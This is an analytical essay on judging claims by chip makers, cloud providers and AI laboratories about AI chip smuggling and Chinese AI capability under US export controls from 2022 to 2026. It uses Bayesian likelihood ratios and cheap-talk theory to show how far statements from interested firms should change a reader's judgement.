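# AI companies as interested witnesses on chip smuggling and foreign AI capability

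## Why judgements about AI chip rules depend on company evidence

Export controls on AI chips restrict who may buy or use the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and their best-known designer is the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China. People disagree about how well this works, and much of their evidence comes from the companies that design the chips, build them into servers or rent them out, and from the AI companies that compete with Chinese developers.

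These firms are interested sources, meaning that each gains or loses depending on whether people believe it. An interested source may still be right, and in this field it is very often the only one with access to the relevant evidence, such as sales records, serial numbers, server logs and customer accounts. Governments can demand some of these records and journalists sometimes obtain others, but companies created nearly all of them.

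### A national law as the working example

The American controls are the main working example of what it takes to judge compliance with a limit on AI hardware. However, they are one country's law, which China never agreed to, and they place duties on exporters and on whoever holds the chips.

Some of the experience would carry over to an international agreement. Inspectors would still have to find out where the chips are and who is using them. They would read the same ledgers and logs, kept by the same companies, which would have much the same reasons to distort them.

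The law behind US chip export controls is a poor guide to how an agreement with China would work. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, points out that selling a controlled chip is not illegal inside China. A reseller in Shenzhen can therefore be part of a breach of American law while obeying local law. Under an agreement, China would have made a commitment and had a say in what counts as breaking it. Washington can change its export rules whenever it likes, and has often done so. It can also prosecute a firm or cut off its supplies to get at the facts, whereas inspectors under an agreement would have only the access that the parties had granted them.

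### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022. The US Commerce Department's export-control office issued its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on the 7th, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, lower-specification chips for the Chinese market, as Business Today recounts.
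- October 2023. The bureau extended the controls to chips that designers had engineered to fall just under the earlier limits, and to overseas companies with headquarters in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.
- January 2025. The outgoing Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, most other countries with some limits, and adversaries with strict controls. That summary comes from Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), in which the AI laboratory argued for keeping and tightening the rule. In May, days before the start date, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce it.
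- April 2025. Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. Business Today calls this a ban, and that was its effect. In July the administration let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, after which, Epoch AI note, China itself restricted H20 imports.
- December 2025. On the 8th President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Case-by-case review of licence applications followed under a rule of January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
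- November 2026. A rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the 19th. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) the US government also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies that have a US headquarters or parent.

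As of early December 2026, the H20 and H200 may be exported to vetted Chinese buyers under licence. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Reuters attributes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 17 November, however, Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

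Because the export rules have changed repeatedly, a claim that "banned chips" reached China is hard to assess without knowing the chip model and the month of the shipment. For example, an ordinary Chinese buyer could receive an H20 without a licence in February 2025, but the same shipment would have needed one in May.

### One server, from chip maker to remote user

In early 2026, a company could sell a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided the buyer was not headquartered in China.

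Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia usually sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other firms' components and supply the finished servers to data centres and cloud companies, according to ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*. Nvidia's best records therefore cover the first sale, showing which chips it sold, how many, and to which manufacturer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that chips leak out later, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". It suits a chip maker to place the problem there, but that is also roughly where its own records become less complete.

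Nvidia has some information about its chips further along the supply chain. Its staff inspect certain large installations. Press reporting quoted by Epoch AI describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit. An inspector can count the machines present that day but can't establish where they will be a month later. Reuters reports that Nvidia has also built software that could indicate which country a chip is running in, but that customers can choose whether to use it.

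The server maker, such as Super Micro or Dell, holds the next set of records, which cover the order, the build of each machine, the delivery address and whatever the buyer said about the use. These records can mislead if the named buyer is acting for someone else. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, the indictment describes a purchasing company with no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered, and a network of brokers who sent the servers on. No court had tested those allegations when Epoch AI wrote. If they are true, an auditor reading only the sales file would have found a delivery to a customer outside China and no record that the servers were sent on.

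Distributors and brokers, sometimes several in a chain, sit between the server maker and the data centre. Each knows whom it bought from and whom it sold to. Our server is easiest to lose track of at this stage, because a broker who has sold it into China holds the only document that would prove the sale and has a strong incentive to keep it private.

If the server reaches Malaysia, the data-centre operator becomes the best-informed party, because it knows which machines are in its racks and who pays for them. An outsider can check for missing machines by comparing import records with a physical count. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, depends partly on such a comparison.

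When a customer logs in from another country, the operator sees an account, a payment and the amount of computing used, but may not see who is behind the account. The customer could be a subsidiary with a Chinese parent, or a firm from a permitted country training models for a Chinese one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, gives the second possibility as a reason to check more distant customers.

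The legal test makes the operator's knowledge matter even more. The November rule applies when a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or those of certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of a chip's computing power, summed over all the chips in use. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Our one server is about 1% of that. Whether renting it out needs a licence under this test depends on what else the same operator, and any data centre linked to it, is renting to such customers. Hardly anyone outside the business can calculate that total.

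The US government has tried to make exporters find out who a data centre's customers are. Exporters must now obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including their ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not or cannot supply these records, that is a warning sign, and an exporter who goes ahead without resolving it is presumed to know of a violation. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would make smaller cloud providers use a tool to verify the identity and location of their users, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

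As a result, more firms will hold the data, but mostly as copies. If Nvidia reports that a Malaysian operator has no large Chinese customers, but learned this from the operator, its report is not independent evidence. Corroboration would have to come from someone who found out another way.

### Diversion, smuggling, remote access and distillation

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place that its export licence or the law does not allow. Smuggling is diversion by concealment, for instance through false papers or shell companies. An operator that misreads its licence and openly hands servers to a barred customer has diverted them, but calling it a smuggler implies an intent that somebody would have to show.

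Remote access means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network. For most of the period since 2022, Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them this way. The November 2026 rule complicates the terms slightly. In the bureau's view, a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer", so a server can now be diverted in the legal sense without being moved.

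Distillation is a separate practice that involves training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer needs chips for this training, but it does not have to take or rent the rival's chips. The records are also different, because the company whose model answered the questions holds the account names and logs.

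People confuse these because each can help explain why a Chinese model performs better than expected. Licensed H20s and H200s, chips designed in China and made in foreign factories, and good engineering can also help explain it. A strong model is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

### Four separate findings

Much of the public argument slides between four claims that need different proof.

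The simplest claim is that a chip is in China. A photograph with a serial number might establish that, but not that anyone broke the rules, because the chip may have come in under licence or before the relevant control existed. An allegation that chips were diverted also doesn't establish that they reached China. Epoch AI note that the Super Micro indictment covers $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors explicitly claim that they reached China for only $510 million worth, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe the share was at least half.

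A finding that a Chinese firm used chips remotely depends on the operator's accounts and logs, and does not show whether any hardware crossed the border. Epoch AI excludes such use from its smuggling estimate.

The law on remote use is unusually unclear, so two people could agree on every fact about a data centre in 2025 and still disagree about whether it complied. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. It now reads its October 2023 rule as having already required a licence where a Chinese-headquartered company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the computing. Lawyers are sceptical. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls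 the bureau's assertions about past arrangements "contestable", and WilmerHale observe that the bureau had earlier pressed Congress for a new statute, apparently because it thought it lacked the power.

Even where the rule is clear, the new data-centre control depends on what the exporter or operator knew, and under these regulations knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Internal emails and customer files might establish that knowledge where chip counts cannot, but the firms hold those records too.

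The last claim is that a state is responsible. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for acts of its officials, or conduct it directs, that breach its obligations. China has no obligation under an American export rule, so even proof that Beijing had organised a smuggling route would not make it a violator in the way that breaking an agreement would. The US government comes closest to this idea in the November rule, where it warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. The warning applies to places such as Malaysia and Singapore as well as China. It is a unilateral threat of trade measures, and the US government itself decides what counts as toleration. Under an agreement, somebody would have to show what officials in the accused country knew and what they failed to do about it, and a chip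 maker's sales records are unlikely to show either.

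## What each kind of firm gains or loses by being believed

A company's commercial stake in a claim is the revenue, cost, legal liability or competitive position that depends on people accepting it. A stake has a direction (the answer that leaves the firm better off) and a size. The size is easy to overstate, because only the money that depends on the claim counts. If Nvidia sells gaming chips in Shanghai, and no finding about smuggled AI servers would stop those sales, they are not part of its stake in the smuggling question.

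Liability can matter even when no sale is at risk. Because the export rules depend partly on what an exporter knows, an exporter that voices a suspicion may be creating evidence against itself. A chip maker can also be sued over what it tells investors. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) describes a lawsuit that shareholders first brought in 2018, alleging that the company and some of its executives misled them about how far cryptocurrency mining was driving demand for its GPUs. A judge dismissed the case in 2021, an appeals court revived part of it, and in March 2026 the trial court let it go ahead as a class action. The allegations remain unproved, but a chip maker may have to pay damages over what it said about who was buying its chips, which gives it a reason to take some care in what it tells investors.

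Having a stake in being believed does not make a firm dishonest. A stake is a fact about the firm's position, which outsiders can often look up. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, which people can have without noticing. Dishonesty means saying what you believe to be false, or arranging true statements to mislead. Many convenient beliefs in this field are probably sincere, partly because people's views affect where they work. Someone who thinks selling advanced chips to China is dangerous is more likely to work at Anthropic than on an Nvidia sales team. Each company's statements could therefore closely match its interests without anyone lying. This makes the sincerity of a firm with a stake weak evidence that it is right, and proof of its bias would not show that it had falsified a record.

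### Which claims help which firms

| Kind of firm | Helpful claim about smuggling | Helpful claim about Chinese capability | What pulls the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Little diversion happens, and it happens after the first sale | China can manage without American chips, so refusing to sell achieves little | Shareholders want to hear that Chinese chips are far behind |
| Server maker | The buyer deceived us | None that is obvious | It needs the chip maker's goodwill and supply |
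| Large US cloud provider | The problem lies with small foreign operators | Chinese buyers are competing for scarce chips | Worldwide limits also hamper its own data centres abroad |
| US AI laboratory | Diversion is large and the rules need tightening | Chinese rivals are close behind, thanks to American chips or copying | Investors want a secure lead, and the laboratory needs the chip maker's products |
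| Accused firm | Our purchases and rentals were lawful | Our results come from good engineering | A settlement may reward an admission |

**Chip makers.** Nvidia took $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Observer quotes this figure in its account of the company's China lobbying. It is only a rough guide to Nvidia's financial stake in export policy, because Nvidia classifies direct customers by headquarters and warns that the end customer and delivery address may be elsewhere. Shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. PC and workstation chips can't easily account for the other $7 billion, since the whole division that sells them took in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Much of the remainder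 probably came from networking gear, or from data-centre equipment that Chinese-headquartered companies bought for sites outside China.

Nvidia's figure for sales to China would mostly leave out diverted chips. If a server maker in Taiwan or California buys a chip and a broker later sends it to Shenzhen, Nvidia records the sale under Taiwan or the United States.

The H20 gives a better idea of what a single rule can cost. When Washington imposed its licence requirement in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments, equal to about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. That August, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. Nvidia took a further $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of 2026 and blames Chinese government restrictions for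 the chip's poor sales. It also has to bring each licensed H200 into the United States for inspection, which incurs a 25% tariff that it says it can't pass on to customers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

By mid-2026 Nvidia had few sales of AI chips to China left, so it was rather out of date to say that it played down smuggling to protect them. It had more at stake in regaining the Chinese market and in avoiding checks that would slow its sales everywhere else. Its accounts don't show what either is worth.

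The people who speak for a company have financial stakes of their own. Huang held about 3.5% of Nvidia's shares in November 2026, according to Observer, when the company was worth around $4 trillion. A 1% move in the share price was worth about $1.4 billion to him. Lobbying budgets are a much poorer measure of what is at stake. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) puts Nvidia's spending that year, in an effort against one export bill, at $3.5 million, which the company's sales brought in roughly every ten minutes.

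**Server makers** earn money on a sale whoever the buyer is, but face prosecution if they knew the buyer was a front. The Super Micro indictment gives a sense of the sums, though its $2.5 billion is the alleged value of the technology, not anyone's profit. A server maker also has reason not to blame Nvidia in public, because Nvidia's chips are in short supply and it would have little to sell without them.

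**Cloud providers.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain if officials see evasion as a problem of small operators in places such as Malaysia, because rules aimed at those operators send customers to the big American firms. The exclusion for US-headquartered companies in the November 2026 rule is the sort of provision they would want. They also have a great deal invested in particular laboratories. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to a Wall Street Journal tally quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Chinese competitors took Anthropic's customers, those cloud companies would have to worry about losing their own customers.

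Among AI laboratories, Anthropic is the best documented, because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and substantially all of it comes from AI products.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, threaten that income, and Chinese firms make some of the strongest. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July, so the pressure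 doesn't come only from China. But a laboratory under this pressure gains if governments believe its Chinese competitors depend on smuggled chips or copying, since the likely remedies would raise those competitors' costs.

Laboratories also want the chips for themselves. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early-2026 pace. A rule that kept chips out of China could leave more for American renters and lower the price. But blocking licensed sales in mid-2026 would have helped only slightly, because Nvidia was shipping so few of those chips.

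Anthropic's audience affects what it has reason to say. Investors would like to hear that its lead is safe, but companies can be held liable for leaving risks out of a prospectus, so their lawyers include many. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that others may distil its models and launch cheaper products. The warning may well be right, but Anthropic would have had to include it even if it thought the risk was modest.

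A cloud company or developer accused of smuggling may lose its chip supply, and its managers may face criminal charges. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling, according to New York Times reporting that Observer cites. A guilty firm is almost as likely to deny smuggling as an innocent one, so a denial is little evidence of innocence. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to credit their own engineering, because customers and investors pay for skill that the firm can use again.

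### Rivals, customers and shareholders

In early 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule, saying it would backfire and limit American technological influence. Anthropic mostly supported it, Combs reports in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*. Combs does not say whether Amazon supported or opposed the rule.

By November the sides had changed. The GAIN AI Act, which its sponsors wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, would have required chip makers to satisfy American demand before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed it and Nvidia opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports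 to China* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story and that Amazon declined to comment, so the evidence for Amazon's position is weaker than the headlines suggest.

Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule in the spring and supported the GAIN AI Act by the autumn, and both positions meant more chips for Microsoft. The Diffusion Rule limited the chips it could put in data centres abroad. The GAIN AI Act would have given it priority over Chinese buyers, and investingLive points to a clause that would also have let "trusted entities" export without a licence.

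On 18 November 2025, four days after investingLive described this split, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. Its initial computing commitment under the partnership was up to one gigawatt on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Investing even part of the $10 billion gives Nvidia a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

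An account of what each firm stands to gain or lose therefore needs a date. Anthropic described the November deal as its first deep technology partnership with Nvidia. The two firms had argued that spring, half a year before the deal, over Anthropic's stories of chips hidden with lobsters and in a false baby bump. In 2026, any statement by either firm about the other comes from a business partner.

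Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026 and had committed to another $25 billion. Its gains on shares in the six months to that date, most of them on paper, were $23.7 billion, nearly twice the $12.4 billion of revenue from direct customers headquartered in China. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant and Nvidia will supply almost all the AI hardware. If Chinese open models undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, Nvidia could lose as an investor and guarantor but gain as a chip seller. It tells shareholders that demand for open models promotes the use of its products.

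Anthropic's connections are nearly as complicated. Google and Amazon own shares in it, supply its computing and resell its models, and both design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. This limits their formal control, but Anthropic can't easily ignore a supplier to which it has promised $110 billion. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-powered computing from SpaceXAI, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from the smaller clouds Nscale and Lambda.

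Anthropic has itself been subject to export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customer access until the department lifted the restrictions. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic admits in the filing that its export compliance has not always worked and that it has voluntarily reported breaches. This record gives Anthropic some reason to look like a keen supporter of controls, but also to want them narrower.

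### Whether profiting from a claim makes it unreliable

People often dismiss interested sources with an argument of this form:

1. The firm profits if people believe its claim.
2. A firm that profits from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. If the firm would make the claim either way, the fact that it did so tells us nothing.
4. So the claim is unreliable.

Premise 1 is a claim about the firm's finances, and it can be wrong. Anthropic profits if tighter export controls hold back its Chinese competitor Moonshot, but it also lists export controls as a risk to the price and terms of the computing power it uses. Anthropic probably gains on balance, though the figures don't prove it. Nvidia more clearly gains from being believed when it denies that its chips are being diverted.

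I'd expect most disagreement over premise 2, which assumes that a false claim costs the firm no more than a true one.

A false claim is riskier for a firm when others can check it. An inspector can count the servers in a named building, and a firm that misreports the number risks prosecution, a shareholder lawsuit and losing the trust of the officials who grant its licences. A spokesperson's opinion of Chinese engineers carries little such risk because nobody can prove it wrong. A firm with several profitable claims to choose from may well prefer the true ones, which are easier to defend.

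Premise 3 follows from premise 2, but only for claims the firm makes without evidence. If Anthropic cites an indictment, the indictment is as credible as it was before, though a reader should ask which documents Anthropic left out.

The conclusion then confuses two meanings of "unreliable". If "unreliable" means that the firm's word adds no evidence, our estimate should stay where it was before the firm spoke, and how far to discount the firm's word in a less extreme case has to be calculated. If it means that the claim is probably false, the conclusion doesn't follow, because Anthropic profits from the claim that diversion is large enough to matter, Nvidia profits from the claim that it isn't, and those claims can't both be false.

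A firm's interest and expertise often come from the same work. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that the H20, though weaker than the H100 for initial training, was very good at generating text, which is a large part of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better answers). Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* reports the submission. Anthropic stood to gain from a ban, and it knew about the chip's uses because it trains such models. Nvidia likewise gains when people believe that export controls hurt American companies, and the $4.5 billion charge shows that the H20 control did. Huang's acknowledgement to the Senate in December 2026 that chips leak out through later buyers supports the general claim about smuggling that Anthropic had benefited from making, but it does not establish the scale of smuggling or the truth of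 any particular story.

Anthropic says it wants tighter controls for national security, because they would slow the development of AI by American adversaries. It asked for agreements against smuggling with any country that hosts data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and for a lower limit on what middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, then about 1,700 advanced GPUs. Those requests would also suit a company with Chinese competitors. Two other requests fit the security explanation better. Anthropic asked the government to raise security standards at leading American laboratories, including its own, and to let middle-tier countries with well-secured data centres buy more chips, which would increase competition for chips. Even these don't settle its motive, since strict security rules may be harder on smaller laboratories than on Anthropic.

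Nvidia's stated reasons concern American influence and the supply of computing power to other countries. In its quarterly report, the company makes a commercial version of the same argument, that demand for its products may fall if developers run open models mainly on competitors' hardware. Nvidia could sincerely believe that what is bad for its sales in China is bad for the United States. That depends on whether American influence over Chinese developers is worth more than the computing power they would gain, which can't be judged from Nvidia's profits.

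Organisations that sell neither chips nor models have taken both sides on the GAIN AI Act. *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for serving American needs first and then considering exports. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the bill would cover older chips that pose no threat to national security. The White House sided with Nvidia. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill, partly because it conflicted with the administration's recent deals on chip sales to China. The government had its own stake by then, since it was to take a share of the H20 revenue.

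## How far an interested statement should change a judgement

To weigh a company's claim, compare how likely the company would be to make it if it were true with how likely it would be to make it if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then takes a short form:

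new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

A firm's stake in a claim matters because it changes how often the firm would make the claim if it were false. A firm with nothing to gain rarely accuses a reseller on thin grounds, but one that gains from the accusation may do so more often, whether through bias or dishonesty. The formula works the same way in both cases, so a reader can decide how much weight to give the firm without settling which it is.

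### One reseller and three statements

Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys from a server maker, and the evidence so far suggests a 20% chance that the reseller diverts chips. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real firm.

First, an AI laboratory that would gain from tighter rules accuses the reseller. It would do this with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds of diversion rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability rises to about 27%.

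Suppose instead that the server maker admits that its customer diverted the chips. This is against its interest because it may face prosecution. It would make the admission with probability 0.3 if the claim were true and 0.02 if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15 and a probability of about 79% that the claim is true.

If the server maker denies the claim, which it would do with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false, the ratio is 0.84 and the probability falls to about 17%. (The 0.3 and the 0.8 add up to more than 1 because a firm can deny something to a reporter and admit it to a prosecutor a year later.)

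An accusation followed by a denial is probably the most common sequence in this field. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.26, which raises the 20% to 24%, so a careful reader should believe almost what they believed before. This assumes that the figures for the denial still hold once someone has accused the reseller. It would be wrong to multiply by 1.5 again each time a newspaper repeats the accusation.

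An accuser with no stake might assert the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. That accusation would raise the claim's probability from 20% to 69%, whereas the interested laboratory's accusation raised it to 27%. The discount for the laboratory's stake is the difference between those two results.

### How the result moves

| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
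| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accusation by a firm that gains | 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| Denial by the seller | 0.84 | 4% | 17% | 46% |
| Admission by the seller | 15 | 44% | 79% | 94% |

The starting probability matters a great deal. Two people can agree on how strong a firm's accusation is as evidence and still put the probability that it is true at 7% and 60%, because they disagreed about resellers before the firm made it.

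Nobody can know whether the accuser's second figure is 0.6 or 0.7, but the difference often hardly matters. If the figure is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the accusation raises the probability from 20% to between 22% and 31%, so it adds a little evidence in any case. The result for the admission is far more sensitive to the figure chosen. If the probability of a false admission is 0.01, the result is 88%, and if it is 0.1, the result is 43%. The best evidence in the example therefore depends most on a guess about a rare event, which is a reason to ask why a particular firm might have confessed to something that didn't happen.

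If only half of guilty sellers denied the claim, a denial would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to 12%. If the seller also says it looked for diversion and found none, the weight of its denial also depends on how often such a search would miss diversion.

A firm's silence is also evidence. The laboratory in the example would stay quiet with probability 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so its silence would reduce the probability of the claim to about 6%. This changes the odds more than its accusation does. When a firm accuses nearly everyone, its silence is more informative than its accusations, provided it had every opportunity to accuse. With admissions, silence is the less informative outcome. On these inputs the server maker admits diversion in about one case in thirteen, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence against diversion.

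### Statements that cost nothing and that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the basic theory. In its model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The paper shows that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

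For example, suppose a laboratory knows what share of the reseller's servers has gone missing, any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and an official wants to estimate it correctly. The laboratory wants the official's estimate to be ten percentage points above the true share, and it is less satisfied the further the estimate is from that target in either direction.

If the official took exact figures at face value, a laboratory that knew the share was 40% would say 50%. An official who understood this would subtract ten points. The laboratory would then add twenty, and so on. The official therefore can't learn anything reliable from exact figures.

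A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the laboratory wants the official to believe a share ten points above the true one, and reports "low" when the share is below 30% and "high" when it is above. The official then estimates 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. If the true share is exactly 30%, the laboratory wants the official to believe 40%, which is 25 points from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30% it prefers "low" and above 30% it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. With a ten-point bias, this works with at most two ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, no division works and the official learns nothing from the report.

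"Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the share to a range of 30 points, while "high" leaves a range of 70. "Low" is also the less welcome message for a laboratory that wants a high estimate.

Crawford and Sobel also show that the receiver's expected result improves as the two sides' preferences become more similar. But those preferences must overlap at least partly for a statement to be informative. The laboratory in the example exaggerates, but it doesn't want the official to believe 90% when the truth is 5%. A reseller accused of a crime usually wants the official to think it innocent whatever the facts are. If the sender always wants the same action from the receiver, every equilibrium is uninformative, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A reseller's denial is therefore informative only if something makes a false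 denial risky.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for chip makers and AI laboratories. The sender in the model knows the truth, but a chip maker knows only part of what happens to its chips after the first sale, and an AI laboratory may have got its smuggling stories from the press. The receiver in the model knows the sender's bias, but an outsider seldom knows the size of a firm's stake or whether a recent contract has changed it. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points out that Crawford and Sobel leave out the case in which the receiver lacks full information about the sender's incentives.

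Some company statements are much riskier to falsify than others. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on communication assumes either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything without penalty. Company statements fall at various points between these two extremes.

### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not easily forge

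A firm sometimes backs its statement with evidence that others can check, such as an invoice or a list of serial numbers. Suppose a server maker knows how many of a customer's ten servers are missing, and can either prove the number or say nothing. If none are missing, it will prove that. An official who knows this will assume that a silent firm has at least one missing. A firm with exactly one missing then does better to prove it than to let the official suspect that more are missing. The same reasoning applies to a firm with two missing, then three, and so on up to nine. Only a firm with all ten missing has nothing to gain by speaking, so the official can infer from a firm's silence that all ten are missing.

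This reasoning suggests that an official could get the facts from a single interested firm, without a rival to contradict it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough to bring out all the facts, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since one side then has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

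In the server example, the official has to know that the firm holds the count, and outsiders usually don't know this. An innocent firm may lack complete records, have promised its customers confidentiality, or have a lawyer who advises against saying anything. Suppose all guilty sellers stay silent, and innocent sellers publish their records if they have them, but half have none. Silence is then twice as likely from a guilty seller as from an innocent one, and it raises a 20% probability of guilt to 33%. If nine in ten innocent sellers lack the records, silence raises that probability to only 22%. Anyone who treats a firm's silence as damning should first find out whether comparable innocent firms publish the same information.

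Listening to both sides is also a weaker remedy when the data is secret. An accuser whose interests are completely opposed to the seller's still can't produce records that only the seller has.

An accusation without checkable evidence can make the accuser's claim less likely to be true. The laboratory in the earlier example made its accusation in 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones. Suppose it accuses with documents in 60% of true cases and 2% of false ones, and without documents in 30% of true cases and 58% of false ones. An accusation with documents then raises the probability of diversion from 20% to 88%. An accusation without them lowers it to 11%, because a laboratory this well placed would probably have had something to show if the diversion had happened. If the accuser had little access or has to protect an informant, the missing documents mean much less, and the probability moves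 back towards 27%, the figure before considering documents.

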